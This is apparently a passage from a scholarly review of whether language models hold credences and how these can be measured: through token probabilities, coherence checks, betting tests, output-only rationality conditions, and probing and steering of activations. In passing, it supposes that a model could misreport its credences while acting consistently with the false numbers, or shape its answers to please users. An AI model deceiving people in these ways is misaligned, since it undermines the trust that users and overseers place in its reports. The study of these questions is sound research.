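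Keeling and Street accept that researchers mean their claims about a model's confidence literally. They reject the idea that such claims are shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence about films and history, not only about the next token. They also reject the idea that researchers only want useful numbers, because many say they want honest models, and honesty requires a distinction between what a model reports and what it believes. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's internal states carry information about which statements are true, but desires that happened to correlate with the truth could carry the same information.

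Even if language models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods measure them. A model's stated probability is sampled at random, so it might be 70% in one reply and 90% in the next. The results of repeated sampling also depend on the settings. If a program samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability is at least 0.6, a model that assigns 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" will output "Yes" every time. Sampling from all the tokens at temperature 1 avoids this distortion, but Keeling and Street say there is still no account of why the spread of answers should reflect a credence, which would require a known mechanism connecting the two.

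Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic about token probabilities. They define a model's credence as the total probability of every way of saying yes, divided by the total probability of every way of saying yes or no. In the earlier café example, this is 0.42/0.70, or 60%. Keeling and Street object to this kind of formula because it leaves out replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the proposition. If "Probably" has a probability of 0.12 and counts as a yes, the result is 66%. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose, because they treat a reply like "I'm sure" as a comment on the model's own confidence, which may or may not match its credence. This is a reasonable way to construct a measure, but it does not answer Keeling and Street's other objection, that rewording a question can change the token probabilities.

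Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, would look inside the model instead. The usual ways of getting people to reveal their credences rely on payment, and it is unclear that a model would care about money even if it could receive any. They propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

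- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answers.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and stays the same when a sentence is rephrased.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way that one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model's estimate expresses a belief or predicts raters' judgements. They have to measure accuracy on settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on such facts, such as "being true and believed by most Westerners".

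Testing whether a model's probabilities are coherent is of limited help in telling whether it judges the cases itself or predicts how people would rate them. A model that predicted the average of perfectly coherent people would pass, because any average of coherent credences is coherent. If Ann gives the café a 90% chance of staying open and a 10% chance of closing, and Ben says 30% and 70%, their averages are 60% and 40%, which also add up to 100%. Real people are not perfectly coherent, and sometimes rate "a truck driver who is also a birdwatcher" as more likely than "a truck driver". A model that makes the same mistakes in the same places, and to the same degree, looks more like a predictor of raters.

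Uniformity and use are harder to satisfy by accident. If one representation tracks the truth across subjects, including those where people are wrong, and altering it changes the model's answers accordingly, then "what most people think" no longer describes it well. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any current model meets all four standards, and they accept that such a representation may not exist.

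Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to explain and predict what it does, whatever its internal states. For example, we can explain why someone takes an umbrella by saying that they believe it will rain and want to stay dry. The explanation needs both the belief and the desire, so we learn little from a single probability until we know what the system is trying to achieve. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein think that software agents provide striking new evidence of beliefs and desires, because they make plans, test their code and try again when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one.

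Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One reply they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Averaging 30 fresh answers would then be more like polling 30 similar agents than measuring one agent more accurately. Another is that the varying answers serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and so need not match what the model believes. On that view the model can still have beliefs, but its stated probabilities are weaker evidence of them. Both replies give researchers a reason to vary the prompt widely before they attribute a credence to a model.

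Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief must meet a standard of truth, as well as representing the world and producing the right behaviour. Someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake if they are not, but someone who only imagines it has not. A model that has only been pretrained has a different standard, because the purpose of its internal states is to predict text. Even an accurate internal model of the world would be there because it helps with prediction, and a false one that predicted the text better would also serve that purpose. Training that rewards truthful answers can change this, as can training on text chosen because it is true, or a camera that connects the model to its surroundings.

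On this view, a model's history is part of the evidence about whether it has beliefs. If developers rewarded correct answers, that supports the claim that the resulting states are beliefs. If they rewarded answers that matched human ratings, the training aimed at agreement, and a state that helps produce agreement may be fulfilling its function even when it is false. A sceptic can reply that two identical networks would then differ in whether they have beliefs, merely because their developers produced them in different ways. Whether that is absurd depends on whether we think belief depends partly on history, as a heart's purpose does, or only on present structure, as shape does.

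### Choices that fit several credences

Leonard Savage's theorem derives a single set of credences from an agent's preferences by treating the agent as maximising expected utility. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also fit other representations, which is a problem for those who tie credences to choices. For example, we could replace every credence $p$ with $b = 9p + 1$, so that 0.6 becomes 6.4 and 0.4 becomes 4.6. These numbers break the rules of probability, since they add up to 11 instead of 1. But every choice stays the same if the agent follows a different decision rule, which in effect undoes the change before weighing the outcomes.

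A second kind of alternative keeps the ordinary rule but lets the value of money depend on the outcome. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the café stays open, and someone is willing to buy or sell it for £6.

| | Café stays open | Café closes |
|---|---|---|
| First reading: credence | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| First reading: value of £1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second reading: credence | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second reading: value of £1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
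| Credence × value, both readings | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Only the products in the last row affect the value of a bet, so the two readings predict the same betting choices. Under the second reading, the person is 75% confident that the café will stay open but would value money twice as much if it closed. Savage's theorem selects the first reading only because it assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on whether the event happens.

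Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that credences cannot simply be facts about preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. We could not infer the monk's credences from preferences, because the monk has none, but the monk could still think rain more likely than not. If Eriksson and Hájek are right, a language model without desires might also have credences, and its choices could never reveal them.

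One reply to Zynda is that $9p+1$ only changes the units, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. That seems right for this example, but the two readings of the café bet differ on how confident the person is. Interpretationists can reply that we should prefer the simpler reading unless something suggests that money matters more if the café closes. They can add that where two readings are equally good, there may be no further fact about which is correct. Someone who thinks credences are real causes can look for more evidence, such as what the person says, how they respond to news about the café, or what happens in their brain.

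The problem is harder with a language model. We can usually assume that a person values £10 about equally whether or not a stranger's café closes, because we know what people want money for. We don't know what a promised reward is worth to a model, or whether it is worth anything. A researcher can vary the stakes and use many unrelated events, which makes it increasingly contrived to explain the model's choices by saying that the reward's value changes with the event, but betting choices alone will never rule out every such explanation.

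## Testing whether the stated probability guides the model's choices

A model's betting choices can be evidence against its having a particular credence, but they cannot prove that it has one. If a model gives a café a 90% chance of surviving and then takes every bet that the café will close, the 90% does not guide its choices. Checking whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another is easier and needs no bets.

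### Coherence

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory.

| Rule | In symbols | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | 70% that the café stays open, 45% that it closes |
| Two things together are no likelier than either alone | $P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$ | 3% that Tomasz drives a truck and watches birds, 2% that he drives a truck |
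| An overall probability is a weighted average over subgroups | $P(A)=\sum_j P(A\mid B_j)\,P(B_j)$ | 60% for all cafés, but 40% for chains and 50% for independents |
| Evidence changes a probability by Bayes' rule | $P(A\mid E)=\dfrac{P(E\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E)}$ | News that is commoner among failing cafés raises the estimate of survival |

An early test came from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, who used combinations of judgements that must come to zero if the judgements are coherent. One such combination is

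$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

Suppose a model gives rain 50%, wind 40%, both 30% and at least one of them 70%. Adding the first two probabilities and subtracting the last two gives −0.1, but coherent probabilities would give 0. The models Zhu and Griffiths tested were often incoherent, and their errors were systematic and resembled people's. When asked about the same event repeatedly, the models also varied most on events of middling probability, as people do. This similarity in variation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because any scale that stops at 0 and 100 leaves little room for variation near its ends.

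Newer models do better under some conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, but that probabilities collected in different conversations frequently break the rules of probability. A model that has just written "70% open" can subtract that number from 100, so coherence within a dialogue may only show that it can do arithmetic. Separate conversations are a harder test because the model's earlier answer isn't in view. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* found widespread breaches of the subgroup rule, and that adding up a model's estimates for small groups gave better answers than asking it about the whole population.

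Studies of how models update on evidence also give mixed results. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable pretrained models follow Bayes' rule more closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models that did not reason in writing could not reliably work out even simple updates. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far several ways for a model to take in evidence departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation.

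An incoherent estimate can be more accurate than a coherent one, because Bayes' rule can give a wrong answer when the numbers put into it are wrong. Suppose a model gives a café a 60% chance of surviving and is then told that the owner has cut the opening hours. It estimates that 20% of surviving cafés do this and 80% of failing ones, which by Bayes' rule lowers the chance of survival to 27%. If the true rates are 40% and 60%, the right answer is 50%. A revised estimate of 45% would be inconsistent with the model's other estimates, but closer to the right answer than 27%.

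Incoherence alone therefore does not show that a model lacks beliefs. People who rate the birdwatching truck driver as likelier than the truck driver still have beliefs about Tomasz. Some incoherence is also noise. If a model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 5 points, the sum of two separate answers has a standard deviation of about 7, so "open" and "closed" will often add up to 93% or 107%. Averaging several answers to each question removes most of this noise, and any incoherence that remains is more informative. A model can also produce consistent numbers that have no effect on anything else it does, so coherence does not show that it has beliefs.

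### The bet test

A bet tests whether a stated probability has any effect on a choice. The simplest version goes as follows.

1. Describe a case and ask the model for the probability of an event. Suppose it says 0.30.
2. Describe the same case in a fresh conversation and offer a bet that gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it does not. Declining gains and loses nothing.
3. Work out the expected gain from the stated probability: $0.30\times4-0.70\times1=0.5$ points.
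4. Check whether the model accepts, as it should if it wants points and 0.30 is its credence.

With a gain of $r$ points, a loss of 1 and a probability of $p$, the expected gain is positive when

$$pr-(1-p)>0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{r+1}$$

At $r=4$ the threshold is 0.20, so a model that states 0.30 should accept. If it refuses, it is either not treating 0.30 as the probability, not trying to maximise its expected points, or both. The refusal alone does not show which. The model might be averse to risk and give more weight to losing a point than to gaining one. If losses count double, the threshold rises to $2/(r+2)$.

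| Gain if the event happens | Expected gain at 0.30 | Threshold | Threshold if losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20% | 33% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 10% | 18% |
| 19 | 5.0 | 5% | 10% |

If a model puts an event at 30%, refuses to risk one point to gain 4, but accepts when the gain is 9, its choices fit well with caution about risk. One refusal is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher needs to vary both the payoffs and the events. If the model refuses to risk a point for a gain of 4 on an event it puts at 30%, but reliably accepts the same bet on an event it puts at 25%, no fixed attitude to risk can explain both choices, so something other than the stated probability is affecting at least one of them.

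Risk aversion also cannot explain why a model answers when its stated confidence is too low. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. The model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and a cautious model should require even more confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but failed to use it to limit their losses. Even under severe penalties, they acted as though mistakes barely affected their score.

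A model can also make a bad choice by acting on a wrong estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested overestimated its probability of succeeding at a task, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. A model that gives itself an 80% chance, takes on the task and fails may still have acted consistently with that estimate. The bet test therefore has to compare the model's choices with its own estimates, regardless of the outcome.

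### Bets, searches and challenged answers

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared stated and computed confidence with behaviour in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They began with a fair coin, to check that the models understood betting. A market put the chance of heads at 25%, and each model had \$100 to bet. Someone who wants the highest expected winnings should put all of it on heads. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth should bet a third of it:

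$$\frac{0.50-0.25}{1-0.25}=\frac13$$

GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the ideal amount every time. Only Gemma 2 9B ever backed the wrong side.

Pal and colleagues then used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training cut-offs. They asked each model for its probability, showed it the market's, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet the other way more than half the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting would have been. Each model picked the same side under the two goals about 90% of the time, so the choices were not random.

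The models may have revised their estimates on seeing the market's, but that doesn't fully explain the results. If a model's estimate is 70% and the market's is 40%, moving part of the way towards the market still leaves the model above 40%, so it should still bet on "yes". A misunderstanding of odds could explain more. If the model's estimate is 70% and the market's is 80%, the profitable bet is "no", because "yes" is overpriced, but a naive bettor backs the outcome that seems more likely. If the forecasting test scored bets by the profitable side, as the coin test did, it would count this as a contradiction even though the model's belief had guided its bet. A test with a fair coin cannot reveal this mistake, because neither side is more likely, but a test using a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with heads priced at 80%, would.

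In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that would reliably return correct answers, and told them to search only when unsure. No agreed level of confidence counts as "unsure", so they checked only whether models searched less as their confidence rose. Most did, but the link was moderate, and it was close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities. They also told models that their answers were wrong, since a consistent model should back down more often on answers it is less sure of. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open-weight ones.

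Across the experiments, calibration correlated only weakly with consistent behaviour, at 0.17 on average, compared with 0.51 for task accuracy. Each correlation was calculated from at most seven models, so these figures are rough. But they are what we would expect if a model's stated probabilities can be well calibrated without affecting its choices.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Consistency with behaviour (−1 to 1) |
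|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Stated number | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Repeated sampling looks best here, but Pal and colleagues used it only on open-weight models in the experiment with challenged answers, so the rows are not directly comparable.

They offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action, and think both are probably true. The methods may fail to capture the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no stable confidence and work out each choice afresh. The prompt also affects consistency. When models had to add a percentage to their initial answer, their consistency under challenge rose by 0.19 as measured by sampling.

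### Two conditions that need no known preferences

Bets are hard to interpret because we don't know what points are worth to a model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derive tests that work whatever the model's preferences are. They ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so neither can influence the other. This is hard to do with people, because stating a belief can change what someone does next.

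They then ask whether any roughly rational agent could hold the stated probability $p$ as its real credence and make the same decisions. Such an agent chooses each action $a$ with a probability $q_a$, and picks the set of probabilities $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_a q_a\,\big[p\,u(a,1)+(1-p)\,u(a,0)\big]-C(q)$$

Here $u(a,1)$ is the value of the action if the condition is present and $u(a,0)$ its value if it is absent. The term $C(q)$ allows for randomness and habit, such as a reluctance to depart from a default. The only firm restriction is that the value of an action depends on whether the condition is present and not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, any behaviour would count as rational, because we could say that the agent likes diagnosing patients with those details. The set-up implies two conditions.

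Sufficiency means that once we know the stated probability, also knowing the model's choice doesn't help us predict the truth. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it.

| Decision | Patients | With heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose heart disease | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Diagnose no heart disease | 60 | 10 (17%) |

The 30% estimate is perfectly calibrated, yet the model makes different decisions for patients given that same estimate. The model has used information that its stated probability leaves out.

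Monotonicity means that, as the stated probability $p$ rises, choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the condition is present than if it is absent. When the only options are a positive or a negative diagnosis, the share of positive diagnoses should rise. With a third option, such as deferring the decision, checking each share separately is not enough, because deferral may be rare at both very low and very high probabilities. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a weight $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$ and require the weighted sum of the choice shares, $\sum_a q_a d_a$, to rise with $p$. They do not know the weights, so a program searches for weights that meet this requirement, and the model fails the test only if there are none.

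They applied both tests to four medical tasks. Two use real data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and on colic in crying infants, use probability models built by a paediatric specialist. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, giving 16 combinations of model and task.

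All 16 failed the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues judged the size of the failures by predicting each patient's condition from the stated probability, then adding the model's decision as a predictor and measuring how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% |
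| Llama 4 Scout | 15% |

For the stronger models, the stated probability captured most of the information in their decisions. The failures also depended on the task, with an average fall of 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Recalibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression did not remove the failures. We would expect this from the example of the 100 patients, because recalibration turns every 30% into the same new number and so cannot distinguish between patients for whom the model made different decisions.

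The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

Yamin and colleagues interpret a failure of sufficiency as a sign that a model has information it doesn't report. Noise in the stated probabilities could produce the same result. On average, a model's answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Suppose a model's credence is 20% for some patients and 40% for others, but it sometimes gives 30% for both. Its decisions, made in separate conversations, will be positive more often for the patients at 40%, so they add information beyond the stated probability. This can happen without the model withholding anything, and averaging more answers per patient would reduce the failure.

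People might not meet the standard either. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) had people update a belief on new evidence in a series of tasks. They then asked participants whether, when more evidence arrived, they would rather rely on the belief they had reached or go back to the earlier evidence. Most (68%) wanted to go back, especially those less confident in their belief.

In the same study, Yamin and colleagues checked the subgroup rule by asking models for the probability of illness with and without an extra fact about the patient, and for the probability of that fact. Most models were much less coherent than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Coherence and choices need separate tests because models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this test.

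### What output-only tests can establish

Yamin and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of their method. If a model's stated probabilities and decisions satisfy both conditions, then some roughly rational agent with those probabilities as its credences would produce outputs indistinguishable from the model's. If either condition fails, no such agent exists. Therefore, there is nothing further to test using a single decision task without access to the model's internals or assumptions about its preferences.

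Passing this test is consistent with the model believing the probability it states, but doesn't prove that it does. A model could deliberately misreport its credences and still pass by choosing as though it believed the false numbers. A model could also pass by predicting the estimate human raters would give, stating that estimate, and making the decision that fits it.

The tests cannot even determine how high a credence is. Suppose a model with credence $p$ always states $p^2$, so it reports 25% when its credence is 50%. Sufficiency still holds because each stated number corresponds to exactly one credence, and monotonicity holds because higher credences still produce higher numbers. The model passes because its preferences are unknown, and some preferences would make its choices fit the distorted numbers. To determine the level, a researcher has to specify the payoffs and assume something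 about how the model values them.

Using several decision tasks makes the test somewhat more powerful, because a rational agent's credence about a patient should stay the same when only the purpose of the question changes. Yamin and colleagues told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, which rewards honesty. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's probabilities changed by little more than their usual variation, while Llama's changed by about 22 points.

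### One hidden variable behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects with some noise. They ask whether a single number per case can predict how a model will respond to many different prompts.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model decides whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judges whether a particular player is the werewolf. In the scientific domain, it predicts which of two versions of a survey experiment will produce the higher average response. These experiments come from a collection assembled by Ashokkumar and colleagues.

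Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: one for a number, one for a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a range. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 put four thresholds in three different ways:

| Framing | Version with a threshold of 20% |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
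| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as a needless screening |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

An agent that simply maximises expected value should treat all three the same.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder estimate a hidden value $z$ between 0 and 1. They assume that the stated probability varies around $z$, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ rises with $z$ along a simple curve:

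$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j>0$$

They fit the curves on some cases and test them on others. For each test case, they infer $z$ from the three likelihood answers and use it to predict the 13 decisions, or infer $z$ from the decisions and predict the likelihood answers. If the model's answers had no common basis, a single number inferred from one set could not predict the other.

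For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made no detectable difference.

A harder test is to predict choices of a kind the method has never seen. Smolin and Wilder fitted one curve to two of the framings and used it to predict the third, with $\tau$ for the threshold that the prompt implies:

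$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z}-\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right]$$

They also fitted the curve to two domains and predicted choices in the third, then repeated the test with the framing changed as well. For the strongest models the AUROC stayed close to 1, so a curve fitted to other kinds of decision about kidneys and surveys could predict bets about a werewolf. Weaker models' choices were much harder to predict in new settings.

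The stated probability alone provided much of this predictive power. Smolin and Wilder measured how far predictions beat chance when $z$ came only from that number, compared with when it came from all the answers. Chance is 50%, so if the stated probability orders 86% of pairs correctly and all the answers together order 90%, the stated probability provides $0.36/0.40$, or 90%, of the power. For the best models, the measured share was above 90%. This supports comparisons with human ratings, which usually rely on the stated probability alone.

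The strongest model also switched from "no" to "yes" close to the threshold in the prompt. Weaker models often switched at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet, possibly because of risk aversion or a reaction to the word "bet". Their choices still tracked a common quantity, but they did not reliably convert it into a probability.

The results fit the suggestion that noise explains part of the failures of sufficiency. Once Smolin and Wilder allowed for $z$, estimated from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth. The average violation was below 5% of the rate at which the event occurred. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differ from those of Yamin and colleagues.

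A model's estimate can still change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities given after the same reasoning as a choice predicted that choice better than probabilities given after different reasoning, though these still helped. So it may be misleading to speak of "the model's credence", because the credence depends partly on the reasoning in each run.

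For interpretationists, this predictable behaviour is strong support for attributing beliefs to the most capable models. It is also relevant to the "use" standard for belief-like representations, but only as behavioural evidence. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. The hidden number summarises a model's outputs, and the method does not show that the network contains a matching state. Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering, so it could have worked out a new estimate each time and applied the rule in the prompt.

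A sceptic could still argue that $z$ might be a prediction of what a typical doctor would say, since a model that imitated that doctor's choices should be equally predictable. The results make it harder to claim that stated probabilities are unconnected to the model's choices, but they do not show whose judgement $z$ expresses.

### Adding a choice test to a human–model comparison

A study that already has people's likelihood ratings and a model's stated probabilities can add a choice test at little extra cost.

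1. Choose about 200 test cases whose probabilities cover the whole scale. Include some on which the model and the average person differ widely.
2. Ask the model for each probability five times at temperature 1, in fresh conversations, and average the answers.
3. Offer bets in other fresh conversations. A bet that gains $g$ points or loses $l$ has a threshold of $l/(g+l)$, so gains and losses of 4 and 1, 3 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 4 give thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Smolin and Wilder's thresholds stop at 33%, which is too low to test an estimate of 66%.
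4. Put some of the same choices as thresholds or costs, to see whether the word "bet" changes them.
5. Include events with known probabilities, such as drawing a red ball from an urn that is 70% red. If the model bets badly on these, its other bets say little about its beliefs.
6. Ask one group of people for ratings and another for choices, so that rating a case cannot influence the choice. Use the same points and wording as for the model.
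7. Find the probability at which the model, and the people, become more likely to accept than refuse each bet. A consistent shift away from the threshold suggests an attitude to risk, while acceptance that barely rises with the stated probability suggests that the number does not guide the choice.
8. Predict the model's choices on held-out cases from its own average probability, from the human average, and from the payoffs alone. Resample whole cases to get the intervals.

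Researchers can use the same equations to analyse people's and language models' choices. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) fitted one model with four hidden quantities to both, and found that written reasoning brought language models closer to people in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into choices. The language models still differed from people in how they sought information.

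The comparison in step 8 is most informative on cases where the model and people disagree. For the independent café on a busy street, the evidence supports a 30% chance of survival, but many people may say 75%. Suppose the model is offered a bet that gains 1 point if the café survives and loses 1 point if it closes. If the model states 30% and refuses, it is acting on its own estimate. If it states 30% and usually accepts, its choices fit the popular estimate better than its own. If it states 75% and accepts, the two agree, but both could come from the same mistake or from a prediction of what people would say.

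## Looking for the probability inside the model

Tests of choices can show that a single quantity predicts much of what a model does, but they cannot show that the network contains a matching state. To look for one, researchers need the numbers inside the network, so most of this work uses open-weight models. It raises three questions, best taken in order:

1. Can researchers read the quantity out of the network?
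2. Does the same method of reading it work on new cases?
3. Does changing the quantity change what the model writes or chooses?

A "yes" to the first question is weak evidence on its own, because a network carries a lot of information that never affects its output.

### Activations, probes and steering

A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the network computes for that token. These numbers also depend on all the tokens before it, so the activation of the full stop at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

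A probe is a small formula that turns an activation into a prediction. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred labelled sentences, such as descriptions of possible and impossible events, and saves the activation of one token at one layer. A program then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

as close as it can to the labels, where $h$ is the activation. The term $w\cdot h$ multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 1, so the probe gives 0.73. The last step is to test the formula on sentences that played no part in fitting it.

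A simpler method subtracts the average activation for sentences about impossible events from the average for sentences about possible ones. The result is a direction, and the researcher can measure how far any new sentence's activation lies along it.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In the example, subtracting 1 from the first number reduces the probe's output from 0.73 to 0.27. That drop follows from the probe's formula alone, so the evidence has to come from what the model writes or chooses afterwards. Changes of the same size in random directions make a good comparison, because any large enough change will affect a model's output.

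### Directions for possible and impossible events

Lepori and colleagues looked for directions in the model's activations that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire and "yesterday" respectively. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences from Hu and colleagues' collection, subtracted one sentence's activation at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. To classify two new sentences, they checked which lay further along that direction.

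The impossible events in that collection break the laws of physics, so the researchers tested the directions on sentences that are implausible for other reasons. Some were biologically impossible, such as being born with two wings. Others had objects acting as people, as in "The laptop bought the teacher." Averaged over the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability on every distinction tested. They also worked on deliberately misleading pairs, such as research funded by a traveller (odd) or by a microscope (inconceivable), where the less plausible sentence systematically gets the higher probability. Results for smaller models were mixed.

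Lepori and colleagues then tried to predict how people had sorted events. They used a regression to predict the share of people choosing each category from an event's position along three of the directions. They predicted the shares for each event with a regression fitted to all the other events. A second regression used sentence probability instead of the positions. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

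| Someone is about to clean... | Possible, from the directions | Possible, from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a car | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| a road | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| a cloud | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The directions place cleaning a cloud far from cleaning a road, as people do, while sentence probability barely separates them. Across three sets of human answers, the directions also better predicted which events people would disagree about.

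Both model columns, like the figures for staying awake, come from regressions fitted to human answers. The 0.09 therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to predict people's votes, not that the network represents a probability of 9%. The directions also had an advantage over sentence probability because they gave the regression three inputs instead of one. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because three random directions and three of the main directions of variation in ordinary text both did worse than the chosen ones.

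Lepori and colleagues found, without fitting a regression to human answers, that an event's position along the direction from improbable to probable correlated strongly with people's likelihood ratings. But the ratings were for the same sentences they had used to build the direction. The direction was built to separate improbable sentences from probable ones, so some of the correlation must come from the gap between those two groups. Checking the order of events within each group, or using new sentences, would be a harder test.

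The steering evidence is preliminary. Lepori and colleagues added the directions to the activations of two small models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2-2B normally continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards the impossible produced "new song" and "video game", and steering towards the inconceivable produced "smile". On average, the unsteered model gave the endings lower probabilities in the expected order. But some "impossible" endings were possible, such as measuring furniture with a laser, and others were stray bits of code. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, not with steering in random directions. They also did not test whether steering changes a model's answer to a question about how likely an event is.

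### Confidence and the decision to answer

The evidence that an internal quantity affects a model's choices is stronger when that quantity is the model's confidence in its own answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave four models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. In the first round, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, and separately asked for a verbal confidence rating. In the next round, the models could also decline to answer.

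GPT-4o tended to abstain less often in the second round when its confidence in the first had been higher. It abstained on 57% of the questions overall, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%. The fitted curve falls gradually, from about 79% abstention at 50% confidence to about 29% at 95%. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text. But knowing the confidence reduced the log loss of the predictions by only 11%, which left much of the behaviour unexplained.

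Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its average activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and on 25 where it only slightly did. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

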